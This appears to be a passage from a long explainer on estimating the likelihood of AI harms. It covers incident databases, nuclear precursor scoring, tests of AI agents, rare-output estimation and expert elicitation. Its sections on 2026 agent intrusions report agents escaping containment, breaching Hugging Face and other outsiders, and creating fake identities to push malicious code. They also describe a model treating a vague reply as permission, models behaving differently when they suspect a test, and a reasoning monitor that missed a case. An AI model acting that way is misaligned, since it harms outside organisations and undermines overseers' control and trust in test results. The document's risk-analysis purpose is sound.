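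In spot checks, Mylius found that the model's grades for about 20% of incidents might differ from a human's by one or two points. Errors of that size matter most for rare, severe events. Suppose that 20 of 1,600 incidents belong at level 4 or above, and that the model wrongly grades 2% of the others that high. The list of severe incidents would contain about 32 false entries alongside the 20 real ones.

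Human graders also disagree about severity. For MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently graded ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A score of 0.31 counts as only "fair". Several language models did at least as well when compared with the grades the experts agreed on after discussion. That is a slightly easier test, because a compromise between two people is usually closer to a third opinion than the two people are to each other. On these ten incidents, the models graded about as consistently as the experts, but neither group was very consistent.

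### What a count of press reports measures

None of the three collections has the denominator needed to calculate a base rate. The 148 new numbers include 18 for robots, self-driving cars and other machines in the physical world. Without knowing how far the cars drove or how many hours the robots worked, the official can't tell whether these machines are becoming more dangerous or just more common.

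The count also depends on where editors look. Atherton noticed reports of fake election videos in Kosovo, searched the local press and then worked back through older coverage. Judging by their titles, 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Other entries in the batch describe events from 2020 and 2021. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs, but *CORTEX* uses the counts that way.

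Trends in incident counts are also hard to interpret. The AI Index, an annual survey, reported 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to RockCyber, a security company's blog. That 55% rise could come from more harm, more use of AI, more journalists covering the subject or more hours spent editing the records. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* adds that editors keep updating the figures for past years. The OECD reports that incidents have recently received more media attention but make up a smaller share of all AI news. One of its working papers, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, studies how coverage shifts between themes, which is a safer use of such data than estimating frequency.

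Automated collection adds duplicates. The AI Incident Database has one entry for the Hugging Face intrusion, *Incident 1604*, with 12 reports attached. The OECD has at least four, dated 21 July, 25 July, 28 July and 6 August, and a fifth from September that merges the intrusion with a copyright lawsuit. Duplicates are likely because the OECD adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles tend to become separate events. The automated explanations also differ between entries. The 21 July entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classes the event as disruption of critical infrastructure and reports that no customer data was stolen, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) calls it a security breach with "data exfiltration".

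Underreporting is probably a larger problem. Atherton told TIME that all the world's reporting is "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI. For fraud, the fraction is tiny. The database added 27 incident numbers for scams and impersonation in three months, whereas the FBI received about 5,600 AI-related complaints per quarter in 2025, from one country. That is about 200 complaints for each incident number, although the periods and definitions differ and one number can cover a whole criminal network.

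Harm inside companies is even harder to see. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, only 2% of reported incidents arose before deployment, the stage at which the Hugging Face intrusion took place. Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of agents that took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger held 59 public cases on 30 October 2026, with a median of 70 days between the first action and disclosure. If that delay is typical, more than half of the cases that began in the past ten weeks are missing from any count. Only 24% of the disclosures gave the full root cause.

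### Harm that builds up slowly

An incident count weights events of very different sizes equally. In Incident 1477, scammers used an AI-generated picture of a Florida couple's missing puppy to demand money for a vet. Incident 1253 covers a pattern across several chatbots, including about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week who showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

Severity grades should correct for this, but they work badly for harm of the second kind. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built an eight-step procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response and tried it on ten cases. It worked reliably for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, but not for psychological harm from chatbots or for the sexualised fake images that users of the chatbot Grok produced without the subjects' consent, at a peak of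 about 6,700 an hour. Neither case reached level 4 in any category of the severity scale, because the scale's descriptions don't fit distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining scores.

The procedure did escalate both cases, after grouping many small harms into a cluster. The paper puts the images at level 4 or 5 in aggregate, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that no category reached level 4. The aggregate rating looks like a judgement of how severe the harm was, made because the scale had failed to capture it.

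The procedure is therefore weakest on manipulation and psychological harm. By contrast, it treats loss of control over an AI system as a reason to escalate immediately, whatever the damage so far. An official who graded only realised harm would fail to distinguish an agent that escaped and did little harm from one that never escaped.

Laws mostly grade incidents by the harm they caused. Gomez and colleagues point out that both the EU AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, usually require harm before a developer must report. SB 53 would require a report on the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, only if death, injury or property damage followed. No binding AI rule requires anyone to report near misses, and the developers who see them first have the least incentive to publish them.

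### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to rank reactor accidents that hardly ever happen, and since 1979 its Accident Sequence Precursor programme has got information from events that stopped short. Analysts take a fault or mishap at a plant and calculate the probability that it would have led to damage of the reactor core:

conditional core damage probability = P(core damage | what had already gone wrong)

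Analysts start from a model of the plant that contains every safeguard and its usual failure rate. They mark the safeguards that failed in the incident as failed, leave the others at their usual rates, and recalculate the risk.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a storm cuts a plant off from the grid while one of its two emergency generators is broken. The other generator fails one time in 50, and engineers fail to restore power in time one time in 20, so the conditional probability of an accident is 1/50 × 1/20, or one in 1,000. With both generators working, and failing independently, it would have been one in 50,000. The storm did no harm in either case, but an accident was 50 times more likely with one generator broken.

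The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts an event as a precursor if the probability that it would lead to core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if that probability is at least one in 1,000. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had corroded a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the pressure. For a hidden fault like this, the NRC calculates how much it raised the probability of core damage while it was present, counting at most one year. The increase at Davis-Besse, including the effect of two other equipment faults, was about 6 in 1,000, which made it a significant precursor even though it would not appear in a list of nuclear accidents.

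Adding up these probabilities gives a rough accident rate. If 100 reactors have ten precursors in a year, each with a probability of one in 1,000, the total is 0.01 expected accidents in 100 reactor-years, or one in 10,000 per reactor per year. The estimate depends on how complete the plant model is, because any route to disaster missing from the model adds nothing to the total. This is a serious limitation for general-purpose AI, because engineers can't list its ways of failing in advance.

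### How people read a near miss

Near misses can also make people less careful. Space shuttle managers, for example, took each safe return with damaged seals as reassurance. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this effect in experiments reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. Participants read about the manager of an uncrewed space mission that succeeded, failed, or ran into a problem and survived by luck. The manager's decisions were the same in every version. Participants judged the manager of the lucky mission much as they judged the manager of the successful one, and far more favorably than the manager of the failed one.

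In another experiment, participants controlled a Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through bad weather or wait. Everyone had the same information about the odds of damage, but those who learned that earlier rovers had come through such storms unharmed were more willing to drive. Because participants already knew the odds, the earlier safe passages should not have affected their decision. Safe passages would be fair evidence if the odds were unknown, as they are when the count of past incidents is zero.

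Later work by the same researchers with Matthew Cronin found that people took more risk when a near miss was described as a disaster that *did not* happen, and less when it was described as one that *almost* happened. An incident report that ends with "no customer data was affected" encourages the first interpretation. A conditional probability like the NRC's partly guards against this, because the analyst has to work out what would have happened if the remaining safeguards had failed.

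### The agent intrusions of 2026

At the start of 2026 there was apparently no publicly known case of an AI agent breaking into an outside organisation without a person directing it. By the end of September there were at least five. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident is the most detailed first-hand account, and it includes the near misses that came before:

| Date (2026) | Event |
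| --- | --- |
| 8 May | An agent in a training run tries to get around its network limits and fails |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; a team at OpenAI notices around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal system, and shuts it down |
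| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents get onto the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, connects it to Hugging Face and goes public |

OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Each could be explained innocently, since the agents were only trying to complete their tasks and had done no visible harm outside the company. This closely resembles Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, although hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were.

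The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and saw limited internal data. They also used login details that people had left exposed on other services. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports three victims, and the AI Incident Database lists the cases separately. In one case, a Claude model published software that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In another, a research model scanned roughly 9,000 internet targets and compromised a company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

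*OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported in September that an OpenAI agent had intruded into the statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme. There was no sign that the agent had reached patient records. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) reports that agents in training or testing also accessed a research organisation's private data and altered another party's database. OpenAI has separately described models that exceeded their limits in tests by third parties, including the UK AI Security Institute.

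Other cases that look similar belong to different hazards. In one case in the AI Incident Database's group for agents and cybersecurity, Google alleges that criminals used its Gemini model to build phishing sites. The group's Meta cases concern an internal agent whose advice exposed data to the company's own employees, and a support chatbot that reportedly let people take over Instagram accounts. If the official used all 11 entries in the group as her base rate for intrusions by agents acting on their own, she would be counting crimes and leaks along with escapes.

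Reports since then have been harder to sort. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a breach that Spain's data protection agency was investigating in September. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in late October that agents had got in through another company's software. That breach would count only if nobody had authorised it. *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported in December that Perplexity, an AI search company, had blocked the agent, but that related attacks had obtained cloud credentials at two other firms. If a criminal launched that agent, better containment of laboratory tests would not have prevented the attacks.

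Some unverified claims should stay out of the count for now. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA* logs an incident based on a security expert's televised statement that agents had encrypted an unnamed company's files within 14 minutes. It notes that nobody has independently verified the statement. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches. If that were even partly right, a count of five would be far too low.

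### What the score should have been in January

In January there was no known case of an AI agent starting an intrusion by itself, so the official's count was zero. But the AI Incident Database already contained a case in which a Chinese-linked group had used Anthropic's coding agent to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries, which showed that agents could help with an intrusion. A fair entry would have been "plausible, no known case, weak knowledge", with a wide range for the frequency.

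Suppose she had estimated one intrusion in ten years. That is about an 18% chance over the two-year period the British register uses for malicious risks, which gives a likelihood score of 4. A colleague who relied on the empty record might have given it a 1. Her estimate would still have been too low, but the hazard would have remained under consideration.

How much she should raise her January estimate after five intrusions in a year depends on how confident she was in it. In the gamma-Poisson method, she adds the new events to the imaginary ones and the new year to the imaginary years, then divides events by years. If her estimate had the weight of ten years of data, the new rate is (1 + 5)/(10 + 1), or about 0.5 a year. If it had the weight of only one year, the rate is (0.1 + 5)/(1 + 1), or about 2.6 a year. The one-year weight is more sensible for a technology this new. Both rates give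 a likelihood score of 5, because the chance of at least one intrusion in two years is about 66% at the first rate and 99% at the second, but the fivefold difference between them still affects the expected annual loss.

All five cases involved agents from two developers, and at least four came from cybersecurity tests, so the cases are not independent and fixing the tests might prevent several at once. OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* considers the view that OpenAI botched its test environment, but replies that this misses the point because a misaligned AI did go rogue. Scorers have reason to expect a lower rate of incidents once developers repair faulty tests, but not a rate of zero, given how the agents behaved.

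Damage is the less certain half of the score. The accounts describe it in servers, files and credentials rather than dollars, so they give little basis for estimating the average loss. Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed with about 1.5 million access tokens in it. Gomez and colleagues graded the actual harm at 2 to 3 and the potential harm at 4 to 5. Grading actual and potential harm separately would also suit the Hugging Face case better than giving it a single grade.

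Whether the intrusions are incidents or precursors depends on the hazard the official is scoring. If the hazard is "an AI agent breaks into an outside organisation", they are incidents and belong in the base rate. They are only precursors to the AI-run blackout, so each should be weighted by the probability that it would have escalated into one.

She can try the NRC's method with guesses in place of a plant model. Suppose one intrusion in 1,000 hits a grid operator, one in 50 of those reaches the controls, and engineers fail to contain one in 20 of those. At five intrusions a year, the annual probability of a blackout is 0.0005%. If the three guesses are instead one in 100, one in five and one in two, it is 0.5%. The spare transformers pay for themselves if the probability is above 0.05%, which lies between the two results. The number of intrusions is the best-known figure in the calculation,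 but whether she should buy the transformers depends on the three conditional probabilities, which no incident database records.

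## Tests of AI systems as evidence of likelihood

The official had to guess the conditional probabilities in her blackout estimate, but testers can measure some probabilities of this kind directly. They give an AI system the same task many times, under conditions they choose, and count how often it does something dangerous. Unlike press reports, these tests provide both the number of dangerous results and the total number of attempts.

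The result is the probability of a behaviour in a particular set-up, whereas a risk score needs the frequency of harm in actual use:

harmful events per year = comparable uses per year × rate in the test × share that ends in harm

A test supplies the middle term, and only if real use resembles the test.

### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

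Ten in 122 is about 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 14%. That interval assumes independent runs, but these runs were not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

The average also hides large differences between models. AISI's counts allow a separate rate for the two that misbehaved:

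| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| The other five together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

The overall figure of 8% depends partly on how AISI divided its runs among the models. It would probably have been nearer 21% if AISI had used Mythos 5 for every run.

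The result also reflects the test conditions. AISI left the internet open and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block hacking activity, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Mistakes in some prompts made the task look impossible to solve within the agent's limits. OpenAI adds that the prompt named several systems as out of scope but did not explain how agents could and could not use the internet. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

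For the narrow hazard "an agent attacks outsiders during a hacking test with open internet access", the official can use 8% as a rate per run. If laboratories carried out 1,000 comparable runs a year, about 80 would include unsanctioned actions. None of the ten AISI runs with such actions led to known harm, but that result is compatible with a harmful share of up to 26%, so anywhere from zero to about 20 of the 80 runs could be harmful. For ordinary use of AI agents, the test justifies a likelihood above zero but no particular number.

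### Two tests with opposite rankings

AISI later tested for similar behaviour inside a simulation, where agents could not reach any live system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's successor to Sol, completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The classifiers were off again. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval.

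OpenAI's tests put the two models in the opposite order. The security company Socket's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic workplace settings.

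Both sets of results could be right, because they come from different tasks. But a scorer would enter 0% for Astra using OpenAI's figure and 29.2% using AISI's. The official could reasonably use AISI's figure for agents that have a hacking task and no classifiers. She shouldn't use it for an office assistant, and she can't assume that the safer model in one test is also safer in the other.

Anthropic's investigation of its own intrusions shows how much the denominator matters. Anthropic has now found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in addition to the three it disclosed in July. The four comprise seven runs, because one model attacked the same target in four separate runs. Anthropic also built a simulated exercise modelled on the Mythos 5 case. Its figures imply three very different rates:

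| Runs counted | Harmful runs | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 in the simulated exercise | – | about 80% |
| Hacking tests in the first search, where Claude might have had internet access | 6 of 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| All internal transcripts in the widest search | 7 of 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

The highest rate is about 55 million times the lowest. The 80% rate comes from recreating a situation that had already gone wrong. The 481 million transcripts include many in which Claude had no hacking task and perhaps no way to reach the internet. The middle row comes closest to a rate per opportunity, although the first search missed some transcripts with internet access, including the fourth incident. None of the three rates measures how often the behaviour occurs when customers use Claude. Anthropic believes it is unlikely there, but bases this on the judgement that people do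 not normally instruct Claude to carry out a cyberattack, rather than on a count of incidents.

### A trial with a comparison group

When the hazard is human misuse, tests should measure uplift, the increase in likelihood or scale of harm that AI brings. This requires a comparison with people who don't have the AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) made that comparison in a randomized trial, which it describes as the largest public trial of how language models affect novices' performance in dual-use synthetic biology, meaning work that could serve harmful as well as legitimate ends.

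Researchers ran a trial because frontier models already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Such tests don't measure hands-on skill, or whether a novice can get useful answers from a model and apply them.

Among the trial's 153 participants, 5.2% of those with AI help completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. In groups of roughly equal size, that is about four people compared with five. The ratio of the two rates gives an uplift factor of 0.8, but with so few successes, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 2.8. The results show no benefit from AI on this measure, but they are also consistent with AI more than doubling a novice's chance of success.

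In a risk score, this result supports an uplift factor near 1, with a wide range around it, for novices using mid-2025 models. It doesn't show how often harm would occur, because nobody in the trial was trying to cause harm and the trial didn't measure how many people would try. It also doesn't cover experts or later models. The design is strong, because the researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who had received AI help, and independent judges assessed the results. But trials of physical laboratory work take time, and this one came out more than six months after the models it tested.

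### Rates too low to sample

Repeated runs are enough to estimate a failure rate of 8%, but they are nearly useless for a rate of one in a million. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. If a failure never appeared in those tasks, the rule of three would only put its rate below about one in 18,000.

A behaviour that occurs once in a million uses will occur about 1,000 times a year in a system with a billion uses a year. A test with 1,000 runs has a 0.1% chance of showing it, and testers would need about three million runs for a 95% chance. If one occurrence in 10,000 does serious damage, there will be about one serious event a decade. If a filter also blocks 99% of occurrences, there will be about one every 1,000 years. The official would need all of these numbers for her score, and an ordinary test would almost certainly have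 put the rate of the behaviour at zero.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways to estimate such rates without waiting for the event. In their tests, the event was a very small language model producing a particular token (a word or piece of a word) in response to a random input. They first ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested how well each method estimated these probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for the token to appear even once under plain sampling in most cases.

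One approach is importance sampling, in which the tester draws inputs that are likely to trigger the behaviour, then gives each hit less weight to correct for this. Suppose one type of input always triggers the behaviour and makes up one in a million normal inputs. The tester draws 1,000 inputs from a mix in which that type makes up one in ten, and gets about 100 hits. Each hit was 100,000 times as likely in this mix as in normal use, so it counts as 1/100,000. The estimate is 100 × 1/100,000 ÷ 1,000, which is one in a million.

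The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't require finding any inputs that produce the target output. The tester records the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and fits a probability distribution to them. The estimate is the share of that distribution that would produce the target output. One version splits each set of activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part, which turns n real samples into n² artificial ones.

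Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. But importance sampling depends on finding an input that triggers the behaviour. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest targets the search often finds none, so the estimate falls to zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate rare events. For a risk score, a false zero is probably worse than an overestimate, because it can be mistaken for evidence that the system is safe.

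More recent methods estimate the likelihood of whole behaviors rather than single tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's activations to create an unsafe version of it, samples harmful answers from that version, and reweights them to estimate how often the original would give them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts make a model consume extreme amounts of resources. Its estimates for ten open-weight and two frontier models varied substantially between models and between sets of prompts. A rate such as "one in a million" can therefore change when a model's users change, even if the model stays the same.

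### From a thousand queries to a billion

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict failures at deployment from a much smaller test. Their method uses each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produced 100 safe answers might still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method forecasts how the highest probability will rise as the number of queries grows.

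It relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, then over the extreme range log(−log Q(n)) should fall in roughly a straight line as log n rises. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it. In practice, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of Q by the same factor. With invented numbers and a factor of two-thirds, the forecast looks like this:

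| Queries (n) | log₁₀ Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

A set of 100,000 queries would probably include a query that works about once in 60 tries, but a developer who saw only the first two rows might conclude that the model was safe.

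The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than a thousandfold on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the extremes.

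Even a forecast within a factor of ten can be more than one band out on the British register. A larger problem for the official is how far the forecast has to extend beyond the test. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, but a billion queries is a million times the size of a 1,000-query test. They think the trend could continue that far, but checking this would take millions or billions of queries.

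They also assumed that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source. That may hold for ordinary customers whose past queries a developer can sample, but it is much less plausible for attackers, who change their approach when it fails.

### Models that recognise a test

When a model suspects it is being tested, the measured rate of harmful behavior can be too low or too high. People usually worry that the model will behave well because of the test, which would make the rate too low. In Anthropic's replications, the rate may have been too high. Newer models took harmful actions in about 30% of runs, but only after stating, correctly, that their environment was a simulation. They might have been more careful on a real network.

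A model's statements about its surroundings aren't reliable evidence either. During the real intrusion, Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of that transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behavior did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic at first accepted the model's stated belief as the explanation, but now thinks it should not have made such strong claims.

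Disguising a test is difficult. AISI reported in April 2026 that an agent in one of its test environments had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its September results. Nobody knows whether the bias in a given test raises or lowers the result, so the official can't correct for it with a fixed percentage and can only widen the range in both directions.

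### Tests that become too easy

A test also stops being informative when models pass it every time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that by May 2026 the best models were starting to exceed the limits of AISI's cyber evaluations. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

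Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in 12 out of 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Twelve successes out of 12 put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate above about 78% with 95% confidence, but 12 attempts are too few to distinguish a rate of 80% from one of 99.9%. A scorer who had relied on Sol's results would have entered a success rate near zero, but the rate rose close to the maximum within one generation of models.

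A model that succeeds in the test might still fail against a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the differences: no security team was watching, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration error let the models start closer to their target than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber authority, that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But AISI thinks that a larger budget, better tools around the model or a human guiding it could each improve the results.

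For the blackout, the official guessed that between one in 50 and one in five intrusions at a grid operator would reach the controls. Zero Energy is a reason to favour the higher end of that range. It gives no evidence about how often engineers would contain the attack, because nobody was defending the network in the test.

The test also measured the cost of an attempt, which no incident record contains. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so an attacker can afford many failures. If each attempt had only a 3% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 100 of them would cost $16,800 and have a 95% chance of at least one success. The success rate per run can therefore greatly understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

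### Safeguards and attackers who adapt

AISI and Anthropic measured their rates with safeguards off, so the official has to reduce those rates by an uncertain amount before applying them to public products. Anthropic checked which of its defences would have stopped its three main incidents. The classifiers on one released model would have blocked all three, and the classifiers in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

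In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is an input that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, so a filter that blocks 99% of harmful requests today may block far fewer once an attacker finds one.

The one-in-a-million rate could mean that every query has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the behaviour, or that one query in a million triggers it every time. For accidents among ordinary users, both versions lead to about 1,000 occurrences in a billion uses. The difference matters for deliberate misuse, because an attacker who finds a query that always works can reuse it and share it with others. One reason Wu and Hilton give for studying rare outputs is that deliberate attacks can make rare inputs much more common. To score misuse, the official therefore needs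 to know how hard such a query is to find, which the average rate doesn't show.

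## Expert judgement and how far it can be trusted

To assess the blackout risk, the official still needs numbers that incident records and tests don't provide, such as the chance that engineers fail to contain an attack on a grid. She can ask experts on grids and AI. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probabilities or quantities from experts and combine them, and analysts have long used it to assess risks from nuclear plants and volcanoes. It has also produced precise figures for AI catastrophes that have never happened, but some are hard to reconcile with each other.

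### Three ways to question a group

An ordinary meeting is a poor way to collect estimates, because people defer to senior colleagues and to whoever speaks first. In the Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, a facilitator sends all the experts the same questions, and each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The facilitator then circulates the answers and reasons without names, and the experts can revise their answers. After a few rounds, the facilitator reports the group's mean or median and any remaining disagreement.

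In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) chose Delphi because anonymity reduces the pressure to conform and repeated rounds can remove disagreements caused only by misread definitions. But agreement isn't evidence of accuracy, because experts can move towards the middle just to match everyone else, without learning anything about the hazard.

The IDEA protocol allows open discussion but puts a private estimate before and after it. The letters stand for its four steps:

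- **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate.
- **Discuss.** The facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names. The group compares evidence and looks for different readings of the question, but doesn't have to agree.
- **Estimate.** Each expert privately answers again.
- **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the second answers, usually as a simple average.

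Experts give the two ends of the range first because people who start with a best estimate tend to make the range too narrow. When they discuss the blackout, they might find that one engineer assumed operators could run the grid by hand and another assumed they couldn't.

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions. Alongside the real questions, each expert answers about ten test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each one, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answer will fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th and the 50th 45% of the time, and so on. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert's results would differ from these percentages by at least as much as this expert's did.

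The table shows three invented experts, each with ten test questions:

| | Truth below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Carl | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.0001 |

The model multiplies each expert's calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. If Carl's ranges are twice as informative as Ana's and Ben's, Ana gets 89% of the weight, Ben 11% and Carl 0.02%, so narrow ranges don't make up for usually being wrong. The weights depend heavily on a few questions. Ben differs from Ana in only two answers out of ten, but his calibration score is one eighth of hers.

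### Do the weights help?

Weighting is worthwhile only if experts who do well on the test questions also do well on others. The real questions seldom have known answers, so researchers check this by cross-validation. They calculate the weights from some of the test questions and see how well the weighted group does on the rest.

Abigail Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 with 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, using 80% of the questions to set the weights. The weighted group scored higher than an equally weighted group on the product of calibration and information in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in 1,000 if the weights made no difference. The gain came from narrower ranges. The weighted groups were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but somewhat less well calibrated.

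Robert Clemen had earlier tested the weights by leaving out one question at a time and found no convincing advantage. Cooke replied that this test is biased against the weights, because leaving out a question gives more weight to experts who got it badly wrong, and the group is then scored on that question. He has a point, but the measure of success in the 2017 study is the same one that the weights are designed to maximise. The evidence favours weighting for ordinary quantities, but narrower ranges with slightly worse calibration are a doubtful gain for a catastrophe, because the decision may depend on the end of the range that was cut off.

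The weights may also matter less than who is in the group. If three experts give the official's three estimates of the blackout's yearly probability (one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000), their equally weighted mean is 0.37%. With 90% of the weight on the lowest estimate and 5% on each of the others, the mean is 0.064%, and most of that comes from the highest estimate. This mean is still above the 0.05% at which spare transformers pay for themselves.

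### What 272 experts believe about 24 risks

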